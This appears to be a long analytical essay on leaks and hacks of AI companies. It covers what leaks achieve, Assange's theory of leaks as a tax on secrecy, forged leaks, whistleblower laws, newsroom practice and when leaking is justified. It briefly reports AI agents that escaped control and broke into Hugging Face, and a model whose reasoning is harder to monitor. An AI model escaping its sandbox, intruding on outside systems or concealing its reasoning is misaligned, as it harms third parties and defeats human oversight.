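Evidence about AI companies' conduct has mostly come from sources other than stolen material. Writers who sued over pirated books obtained the damaging messages through the courts. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly unsafe testing, claiming that its AI agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI itself had disclosed the best-known of these incidents, the intrusion at Hugging Face, that July.

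A hacked file would be most useful where nobody outside the company knows enough to bring a case. Leaks from insiders provided the information needed for the suit over Nvidia's video collection.

### Customers and partners

Customers leave after a leak if they think staying would hurt them and they can easily buy the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI could drop the analytics firm Mixpanel within weeks because other firms sell similar software. Mercor's customers had fewer alternatives, and only Meta is known to have paused its work with Mercor after the breach.

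Lawsuits may harm a supplier more than losing customers does. Sama, which used to label data for Meta and OpenAI, is winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Mercor's contractors have also sued it, so the breach could still cost it more than Meta's business. The big AI developers are harder to hurt through lawsuits or lost customers, because they can afford long cases and have few competitors of the same quality.

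Leakers may also lose their own business partners. Within days of the first diplomatic cables appearing, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks' material, the firm that managed its web address suspended service, and PayPal, MasterCard and Visa Europe stopped handling donations. WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, said the payment companies' decisions were costing it $650,000 a week. Roberts thought the firms needed little political pressure to drop WikiLeaks, since it earned them almost nothing and involved them in a public fight.

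### Knowledge for rivals

A leak helps a rival if it contains something the rival does not know, can use with its own chips and staff, and would not soon have found out anyway. In May 2026 TeamPCP, whose poisoned software had reached Mercor, offered to sell about 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group said the five gigabytes included code for training, testing and running models. It wanted no more than $25,000 from a single buyer and threatened to post everything for free if nobody paid within a week. Mistral confirmed that intruders had compromised a code management system but said the affected data were not part of its core repositories.

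The price is a rough clue to the code's value. It is one 20,000th of what Chinese developers reportedly spend each year with American data-labelling firms. Either the code was not worth much to a serious competitor, or the competitors who could use it would not risk buying stolen goods. The second explanation matters for hacktivists because a free public release removes much of the risk of dealing with a thief.

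A short technical fact may spread further than the code. People can read a reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought, to check what the model is doing. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people cannot monitor.

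Pachocki was describing a fear, and he had a commercial reason to discourage leaks, but his reasoning is sound. A campaigner might publish such a fact to warn the public, and rival developers would read it as a sign that the technique works. This would work against anyone who wants AI development to go more slowly or more carefully.

### Assange's argument that leaks tax secrecy

Assange, an Australian programmer, set out the theory behind the last effect in 2006, the year he founded WikiLeaks. Leaks, he thought, could damage an unjust organisation by making it afraid to communicate, even if the public ignored what they contained. His essay exists in two versions, *State and Terrorist Conspiracies* and *Conspiracy as Governance*. Neither names leaks as the weapon. He added that step in a blog post on 31 December 2006. Together they make this argument:

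1. Authoritarian rulers depend on plans that would provoke resistance if people knew of them, so they make the plans in secret. Assange calls this collaborative secrecy, when it harms a population, a conspiracy.
2. A conspiracy is a network that thinks. Its members take in information, pass it to one another and work out what to do next.
3. Its power is the total amount of important communication between its members. If they stop communicating, there is no conspiracy left, even though all of them are still in their posts.
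4. Opponents can therefore weaken a conspiracy by narrowing its channels, without removing anyone.
5. Leaks narrow the channels. Leaders who fear the next leak stop using their most efficient means of communication and pay what Assange calls a "secrecy tax".
6. The more secretive or unjust the organisation, the higher the tax, so leaks hurt open and just organisations much less.
7. Unjust systems create opponents and often have only a slight advantage over them. A system that thinks more slowly will lose to something more open.

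In the third step, Assange weights each link between two people by how much important communication passes through it, then adds up the weights. Suppose five managers, one of them the chief executive, all talk freely to one another. They have ten links, and if each has a weight of one, the total is ten. If the other four speak only to the chief executive after a leak, four links remain and the total falls to four. The group has lost 60 per cent of its power in Assange's sense, though all five members remain.

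The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticized several of these steps on the blog Duck of Minerva. Her objection to the fifth was that leaks push people to stop writing things down, but not to stop communicating. Authoritarian governments have planned atrocities without leaving a paper trail. The officials who suffer are those who were willing to document what they did. She also objected that Assange's model describes any network whose members share information privately, including a family, a human rights group and WikiLeaks itself. Assange defined a conspiracy as secret planning to somebody's detriment, but gave no test for which kinds of harm count.

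The sixth step is the weakest when applied to AI companies, because their secrecy is a poor sign of injustice. A company may hide a test report because the findings are embarrassing or because the transcripts would help someone make a weapon. Leaks would make both kinds of secrecy harder to maintain. Even a company with nothing to be ashamed of has methods it wants to keep from competitors, and it will restrict its researchers' conversations if those methods get out.

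Government actions after 2010 support part of the theory. Roberts reported that federal agencies tightened control over access to sensitive information, as Assange would have predicted. But Roberts expected the public to learn less as a result, and WikiLeaks did not want a more secretive government. The leaked cables were also a small part of the State Department's traffic. The department said that it had sent 2.4 million others through different systems over most of the same period, ten times as many.

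The closest case at an AI company is OpenAI's. After the Astra story appeared, OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety expert. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. It said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. The researchers deny leaking anything, and the outside expert denies being The Information's source.

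One of them, Tomek Korbak, said colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the people checking OpenAI's models were the first to be hampered. Outside auditors face similar limits. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff nearly the same access as employees, but it excluded its models' internal designs because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish.

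A leak can make an AI company more guarded, but the company chooses which conversations to cut. It will probably protect those it needs to build its products and restrict contact with outsiders, which it can more easily do without. This is one case, and the firings resulted from a leak to the press. After a hack, OpenAI might have looked for an outside intruder and suspected its own staff less, at least until it knew how the intruder got in.

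### Forged, padded and invented leaks

All these effects weaken if people doubt that the material is real. A leaker may forge documents, mix false or old material in with genuine stolen material, or claim a theft that never happened. Coleman warned that hackers would get better at planting false information in leaks. AI models have since made it easy to write thousands of plausible office messages.

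The best-documented false claim about an AI company began on 6 February 2025, when someone using the name emirking posted in Russian on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, offering more than 20 million access codes to OpenAI accounts. In *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale*, Malwarebytes thought this was too many to have come from tricking users one at a time. It suggested that, if the claim was true, the seller might have broken into OpenAI's login system.

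KELA, a company that tracks cybercrime, found every login in the seller's sample in its own collection of more than a billion records from infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Was Not Breached, Say Researchers* reports that the logins came from 14 sources and that the seller's only other post on the forum had advertised data collected by infostealers. OpenAI told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence connecting the data to a breach of its systems.

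The passwords in the sample seem to have been real, and their owners had good reason to change them, but the story of where they came from was false. KELA could check only the sample, so its conclusion about the other millions is an inference, though a strong one. The correction spread slowly. About a week after the post, Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* still called the claim unverified.

The same article also exaggerated a real exposure, describing the million log entries in DeepSeek's open database as data on more than a million users. The error came from people dropping the unit as they repeated the number, not from forgery, and this happens easily when few readers check the original report.

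A company can usually tell a forgery from a real document, because it has the originals, but the public has little reason to believe its denial. Journalists can check emails more easily than other files, since many carry a digital signature from the sender's mail server that stops matching if anyone alters the text. Exported chats and internal documents generally have no such signature. A forged page in a genuine archive can therefore smear an innocent employee, and once someone exposes the forgery, the company can use it to cast doubt on everything else.

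Genuine documents do not necessarily settle an argument either. In November 2019 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, held up documents on trade talks between Britain and the United States, which he said showed American demands for access to the National Health Service. War on the Rocks' *Hack-and-Leak Operations and U.S. Cyber Policy* describes how researchers then linked the online release of the documents to a suspected Russian operation. Reuters later reported that suspected Russian hackers had taken them from a former minister's email account. Labour lost that year's general election heavily, and people were still arguing about where the documents came from after Corbyn stepped down as leader.

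### Whether a leak could slow AI development

A leak helped to pause an AI project at Meta in June 2026. The company had been collecting data from its employees' computers to train AI. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the programme had caused a leak inside the company, and *'Watching Really Smart People'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) attributed the pause to a staff backlash and privacy concerns. Meta lost one source of training data, and the employees who objected were the ones it needed to build its models.

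Slowing a whole company would take much more, and slowing the field would take more still. If the leading developer stopped work entirely, the best available model would stop improving only until the next developer caught up. That delay could be no longer than the leader's advantage, which may be months, and a leak that also revealed the leader's methods would shorten it. If a developer that was not in the lead stopped work, there might be no delay.

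A general slowdown would need most of the leading developers to agree to it or a government to impose it. In September 2026 several developers came closer to agreeing than they ever had. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within about a week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him.

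Coxon said what many of his colleagues had been writing to one another. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote. A hacker could in principle have published those messages, but Coxon put his name to his opinions and gave up his job over them, so nobody could call them forged or taken out of context, and no other employee lost their privacy. He had also read METR's report, written with OpenAI's permission, on how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. An official disclosure, an outside investigation and a resignation led from that incident to Amodei's essay, and none of them depended on stolen files.

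Agreement that AI development should slow down is not enough to slow it. Some executives feared that a joint pause would break competition law. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese companies had not joined in. Documents leaked from an American company would not remove any of these obstacles, and leaked technical secrets would make the last one worse.

The timing of a leak could make some difference. Roberts argued that the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War leaked in 1971, helped to change policy because the public was already tired of the war and other forces were pushing for the same change. Public concern about AI in late 2026 is closer to that situation than American attitudes to foreign policy were in 2010. Proof that a company had hidden a serious danger could lead a regulator to block one model, or add votes to a bill that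 already had support. A leak is much less likely to create public pressure by itself, and a hack could weaken existing pressure by giving companies a reason to shut out auditors and suspect their own safety staff.

### Which assets could have which effects

The ratings below are judgements about what would probably happen if the material became public. "Case" means that similar material from an AI company or its supplier has already come out through a court, an insider, an exposure or a theft, and the rating reflects what followed. "Inference" means that the rating is based on reasoning or on cases from other industries. Of the 30 ratings, 14 are based on a case. All the ratings for rivals are inferences, because it is hard to trace a competitor's progress to something it read in a leak.

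| Asset | Scandal | Courts and regulators | Lost customers or partners | Help to rivals | A more guarded company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff messages | Moderate (case: Musk v. OpenAI) | Moderate (case: Musk v. OpenAI) | Weak (inference) | Moderate (inference) | Strong (inference) |
| Technical secrets and code | Weak (inference) | Weak (inference) | Weak (inference) | Moderate, for some months (inference) | Strong (case: OpenAI's Astra investigation) |
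| Customer records | Brief (case: DeepSeek) | Moderate, through breach laws (case: Uber's drivers) | Strong for small suppliers (case: Mixpanel) | Weak (inference) | Weak (inference) |
| Suppliers' training tasks and contractor files | Brief (case: Mercor) | Moderate (case: Mercor) | Mixed (case: Mercor) | Moderate, for some months (inference) | Moderate (inference) |
| Records of where training data came from | Moderate (case: Runway) | Strong (case: Anthropic's book settlement) | Weak (case: Runway) | Weak (inference) | Moderate (inference) |
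| Safety documents and drafts | Strong (case: Meta's chatbot rules) | Moderate (case: Meta's chatbot rules) | Weak (inference) | Weak (inference) | Moderate (inference) |

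## Who is harmed, and whether such a leak can be justified

A leak often does the most harm to people the leaker had no quarrel with. An AI company can hire lawyers, publish its own account and wait for attention to fade. Users, contractors and junior staff can do little of this, and many learn that strangers have their files only when they receive a letter telling them so.

### Who pays for a leak

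The harm to users depends on what they typed. If somebody had published the messages that the app Chat & Ask AI left exposed, people who had asked it about suicide might have had to explain themselves to their families or employers. Contractors such as Mercor's can have their interview videos and identity documents stolen, and they can't change their face or date of birth afterward.

Junior employees whose messages are leaked lack the means to explain them. When Greg Brockman's private notes came out in court, OpenAI published more of the text to put them in context. A company has little reason to do the same for a trainee whose messages mock a manager.

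Leakers also misidentify people. After a police officer shot dead Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the Anonymous movement published the home address and social security number of a man it took for the officer, along with the school his children attended. He was not the officer, according to *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* (Delmas, 2018), a philosophical study of politically motivated hacking. The same mistake could easily happen with a leaked archive that names hundreds of employees, several of whom share a first name.

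If a leak spreads details that help someone build a weapon, the victims may never have heard of the company.

Leakers can face long prison sentences. Jeremy Hammond, who passed the intelligence firm Stratfor's emails to WikiLeaks, was sentenced to ten years. Aaron Swartz, a programmer who downloaded millions of academic articles, faced up to 35 years when he killed himself in 2013. The man who leaked Disney's files received a much shorter sentence of 15 months. Delmas reports that the US government suppresses hacktivism with anti-terrorism laws and a law written against the Mafia, as well as the main computer-crime statute. Employees may lose their jobs without a trial, and even without leaking. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in September 2026 deny having leaked anything.

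### How companies tighten control

AI companies began restricting what their own staff could see without waiting for a hacktivist attack. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its controls. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could work only on projects they were cleared for, a practice known as information tenting. Staff working on the reasoning model o1, then code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved an internet connection, and it introduced biometric access checks.

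SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted its staff more closely and sped up the changes after DeepSeek released a rival model that January, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. That is an odd reason for tenting, because limiting what employees tell one another does not stop anyone with access to a chatbot from collecting its answers. DeepSeek's success more likely raised a general fear of losing secrets. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* notes that OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

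Anthropic moved in the same direction in July 2026, when it restricted who could read its full Risk Reports. The company had left its draft announcements open to the internet four months earlier, but it gave other reasons for the restriction.

Tenting, which limits information about a project to selected staff, protects some of the people a leak would hurt, because an intruder with one employee's password can read fewer conversations. But researchers cannot object to a plan that nobody is allowed to tell them about. A hacktivist who published a company's messages would probably speed up the existing move toward tenting, and safety staff would see less of the company's work.

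### Whether staff stop writing down their worries

Critics often claim that leaks make employees afraid to put safety concerns in writing, so later dangers go unrecorded. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released thousands of pages of the company's internal research. In September 2025 current and former Meta researchers told the US Senate that, after her leak, company lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the researchers are right, the leak did reduce what the company put on record, but because lawyers restricted research, not because employees were afraid to write.

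Yet more than two years after Haugen's leak, Meta's head of child safety policy still objected in writing to the company's plans for romantic chatbots. Anthropic's employees were also candid in September 2026, four months after a trial had put OpenAI's founders' private messages in the newspapers. Jacob Coxon's resignation letter echoed what colleagues had been writing in their group chat. So people seem to keep writing candidly to one another even after such disclosures. Formal research may suffer more because it passes through lawyers.

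The OpenAI case best supports the critics, because Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said his colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns, but he blamed the firings for this. Employees had been afraid of their employers long before that. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts his case and the open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that June. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

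In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing is retaliation, and that the remaining employees will judge for themselves whether it was.

Lawsuits also expose private messages, so even a company that had never suffered a leak would have reason to be careful about what its staff wrote. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this caution comes from leaks. Leaks probably do add to it, but less than fear of the employer does.

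### An argument for leaking

The case for a justified leak can be set out in six steps:

1. The company is hiding a serious wrong or a serious danger to the public.
2. Lawful ways of bringing it to light have failed.
3. The leaker publishes only the material that proves it.
4. The expected good of publishing is greater than the expected harm.
5. A leak that meets these four conditions is permissible even if it breaks the law.
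6. So the leak is permissible.

Delmas proposes similar conditions for leaking government secrets. The leak must expose serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker must try lawful means first and take care to limit the harm. Delmas thinks Edward Snowden's disclosures about American mass surveillance met these conditions. She also counts some outsiders as whistleblowers, including Hammond, because he exposed Stratfor's spying on activists.

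She classes hackers who set out to punish a wrongdoer as vigilantes, and she thinks they are mostly unjustified. To be justified, they would have to target a real wrongdoer, endanger no individual, and act where the authorities can be expected to do nothing. Leaking the same stolen file could fall into either category, depending on the hacker's motive. A hacktivist who publishes a memo to warn the public has a much better case than a hacker who publishes an archive to hurt the company.

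Delmas argues that leaking state secrets is wrong partly because the leaker overrides the state's authority to decide what stays secret. No AI company has that authority. But citizens also have a stronger claim to know what their government does in their name than to know what a private firm discusses. A leak from an AI company is therefore easiest to justify when it reveals a danger to the public and hardest when it reveals conduct that is merely embarrassing.

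**Whether the hacker can know of a hidden wrong.** An employee usually sees the evidence before deciding to leak it, but an outsider has to break in to find out whether there is any. In 2008 David Kernell got into the email account of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president, and then lamented, as Coleman records, that "there was nothing there, nothing incriminating". He had invaded her privacy without exposing any wrongdoing, and he was later prosecuted.

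The philosopher Kenneth Himma raises a related objection in *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*. He argues that people need adequate reason to believe they are right before they impose burdens on others, and that deep disagreement among reasonable people is a sign that they lack such reason. His extreme example is Paul Hill, who murdered a doctor who performed abortions. Many thoughtful people disagree about whether AI companies are moving too fast, so the objection counts against a hack meant to protest AI development in general. It is weaker against a leak that shows a company lied about a test, because hardly anybody defends such lying.

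A hacktivist could also have good evidence of wrongdoing beforehand, as reporters did about Hacking Team before anyone stole its emails. An activist with only a hunch about an AI company is more like David Kernell, who broke into Sarah Palin's email in 2008 hoping to find something damaging.

**Whether lawful means have failed.** Himma argues that people in a democracy can usually make their case without breaking the law, and that those who break it anyway claim more say than their fellow citizens. Delmas replies that the internet has no equivalent of the street, and that protesting against a company on a personal blog is "akin to shouting from one's living room". That is a fair point about protests against internet companies, but people do protest outside AI companies' offices, so an outsider who has tried little beyond posting online cannot claim that lawful means have failed.

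Delmas faults WikiLeaks for releasing the Democrats' emails in bulk and unedited in 2016. But even a leaker who publishes only what matters invades many people's privacy before publishing anything, because somebody has to read the archive to find the relevant pages. Another thief may also steal the archive from the leaker.

**Whether the good exceeds the harm.** The harm to bystanders is nearly certain, while the good depends on journalists, officials and the public acting on the leak, which they often don't. Himma goes further, arguing that nobody may deliberately do significant harm to innocent people just to express a view, at least in a democracy with free speech. That leaves some room for leaks that serve as warnings, since someone who publishes proof that a product is dangerous is trying to prevent an injury, not just express an opinion.

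The fourth step also compares a leak with doing nothing, which may well be worse. The leaker should instead compare it with the least harmful way of achieving the same good, which could be publishing a redacted page, calling a reporter or reporting to a regulator.

**Whether the leaker must face the law.** The fifth step does not require people who break the law in protest to accept the legal consequences, but Himma thinks this is essential. The civil-rights protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters waited for the police. Himma does not think it is enough to claim an act under a group's name, since terrorists do that too. Nearly all hack-and-leaks fail this standard because the hackers hide.

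Delmas rejects the requirement, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He had in mind a nearly just society whose authority protesters accept, and Delmas thinks the internet is nothing like such a society. One member of Anonymous, accused of promoting lawlessness, replied, "We are not concerned with legality but with legitimacy." Delmas also hesitates to require good motives, because a self-interested source can reveal something the public needs to know.

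She seems right about motives. If a rival's spy released one genuine, carefully redacted page proving that a model was dangerous, the public would be better off, whatever it thought of the spy. Anonymity is harder to judge. Ten years in prison is a harsh sentence for revealing a real danger, but the public cannot question an anonymous leaker about what they left out. A newspaper that knows its source's identity can solve part of this problem.

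Campaigners against AI mostly protest in ways that Himma could accept. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the training of more powerful models, holds peaceful demonstrations and rejects violence. Stop AI, a smaller group, also says it is non-violent but breaks the law openly. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and let the police arrest them. Neither group is known for hacking. If either stole data anonymously, it would lose the moral standing that comes from protesting in person, and companies could then portray ordinary protesters as a security threat.

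### Lawful routes for people with something to report

How demanding it is to try lawful means before leaking depends on the options available under the law, and employees have many more of them than outsiders do.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, people inside the company with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
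| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public under certain conditions | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and a "substantial and specific" danger to the public | Federal officials, Congress, the employer | Pending in Congress |

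SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. The law probably wouldn't protect an engineer who came across a suppressed test by accident, because assessing catastrophic risks is not part of an ordinary engineer's job.

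Most states protect only workers who report a breach of the law, but Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception with broader protection. Laguerre (2026) reports in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, opened a confidential portal in September 2026 for people who know of unsafe conduct at AI companies. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, James's office also plans to use federal computer-crime law against hacking. A hacktivist who submitted a stolen file through the portal might therefore be admitting the hack to the office that would sue over it.

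The European directive is the only law in the table that sometimes protects people who go to the press. It covers workers who have reported to an authority and seen no proper action within three months (six in some cases), or who reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. It also excuses workers for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as breaking into a computer system.

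Congress has been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. The bill would cover lapses that could let thieves or foreign governments take AI technology, so it would probably protect an employee who took worries like Leopold Aschenbrenner's to federal officials. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment, as one model did when it reached Hugging Face. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support the bill.

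Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but it was still pending in November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the defence bill's prospects are uncertain because control of Congress is about to change. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that a House package could also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. An employee deciding whether to speak up this winter has to rely mainly on state law.

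### How newsrooms decide

Journalists can use material that a hacker has stolen, within limits. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held in Bartnicki v. Vopper that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public dispute, because he had taken no part in recording it. But journalists may not commission a theft. When a journalist asked Coleman in 2014 how to let hackers know which topic he was investigating, she reminded him that it was illegal to seek their help.

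Beyond the law, editors have to decide whether the material is genuine, whether the public needs it and whose privacy it invades, and they consider who supplied it and why. Journalists don't always agree on the answers. When a federal regulator published more than 600,000 emails by employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron, the Wall Street Journal objected that this violated the employees' privacy, while one journalist defended the release as a view into a corrupt company.

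Editors have become more wary of hacked material since 2016, when newspapers reported at length on the Democrats' stolen emails. In 2024 Politico, the New York Times and the Washington Post all received internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign, including a research file on his running mate, JD Vance. American officials blamed Iranian hackers. All three organisations reported the hack but did not publish the file. An independent journalist later did, so a determined leaker can still make a document public when newsrooms refuse to publish it.

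A leaker with a genuine document can take it to a newsroom, which can check the facts, remove names and ask the company for its side, as Reuters did with Meta's chatbot rules. Many newsrooms accept files anonymously through SecureDrop, a system that the Freedom of the Press Foundation manages. But editors may not be interested. Bev Harris, who found the voting-machine company Diebold's files online, sent more than 100,000 bulletins to editors and producers before the New York Times ran a story on the flaws. It took her a long time, but she did not have to publish the files herself to get coverage.

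### Four imagined leaks

Suppose a hacktivist publishes three years of an AI company's staff chat, and a few messages in it show managers hiding a safety failure. The leak reveals a real wrong, but it is not justified, because thousands of other messages expose people who had nothing to do with it. The hacker could have revealed the same wrong by giving only the few relevant messages to a reporter. If the hacker had no particular wrong in mind before breaking in, the break-in was reckless, and even carefully selecting what to release afterwards would only have limited the damage.

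**One suppressed safety test.** The hacktivist publishes a three-page report showing that a model gave dangerous advice to distressed users, which the company had publicly denied. This is the strongest of the four cases for leaking, because the report proves that the company lied about a danger to the public, and removing the testers' names would spare nearly everyone else harm.

Whether the leak is justified depends largely on how the leaker got the report. An employee who had first told the attorney general and seen nothing happen would have the strongest justification. Someone who found the report on an open server could take it to a regulator or a reporter without breaking in anywhere. An intruder would have to show that there was already good evidence of the lie, that no insider or regulator was likely to reveal it, and that people would come to harm in the meantime. Those conditions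 could all hold, but intruders who think they do will often be wrong.

A hacktivist might publish a million users' names and chats to prove that an AI company stores them carelessly. In 2015 a group calling itself the Impact Team published the details of users of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, supposedly to denounce its weak privacy protections. Delmas accepts that exposing security flaws can be a worthy aim but argues that publishing users' details does nothing to achieve it. Wiz, for example, exposed a security flaw at DeepSeek without releasing any chats.

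Suppose now that the suppressed test report concerns biological weapons and includes the questions and answers that alarmed the testers. Publishing all of it might add a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to one expected death. That probability is invented, but any real estimate would be uncertain, and nobody could withdraw the instructions if publishing them proved to be a mistake. The leaker might reply that exposing the lie could save more than one life by forcing the company to fix the model.

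That reply would have some force if the only alternative were silence, but the leaker can also expose the lie by giving a regulator the whole report and a newspaper only the redacted conclusion. The only added benefit of publishing the whole report, to weigh against the expected death, is that the public could check the testers' work for itself. If officials then did nothing with the full report, the leaker would have good reason to publish more about how they had handled it, but still not the instructions.
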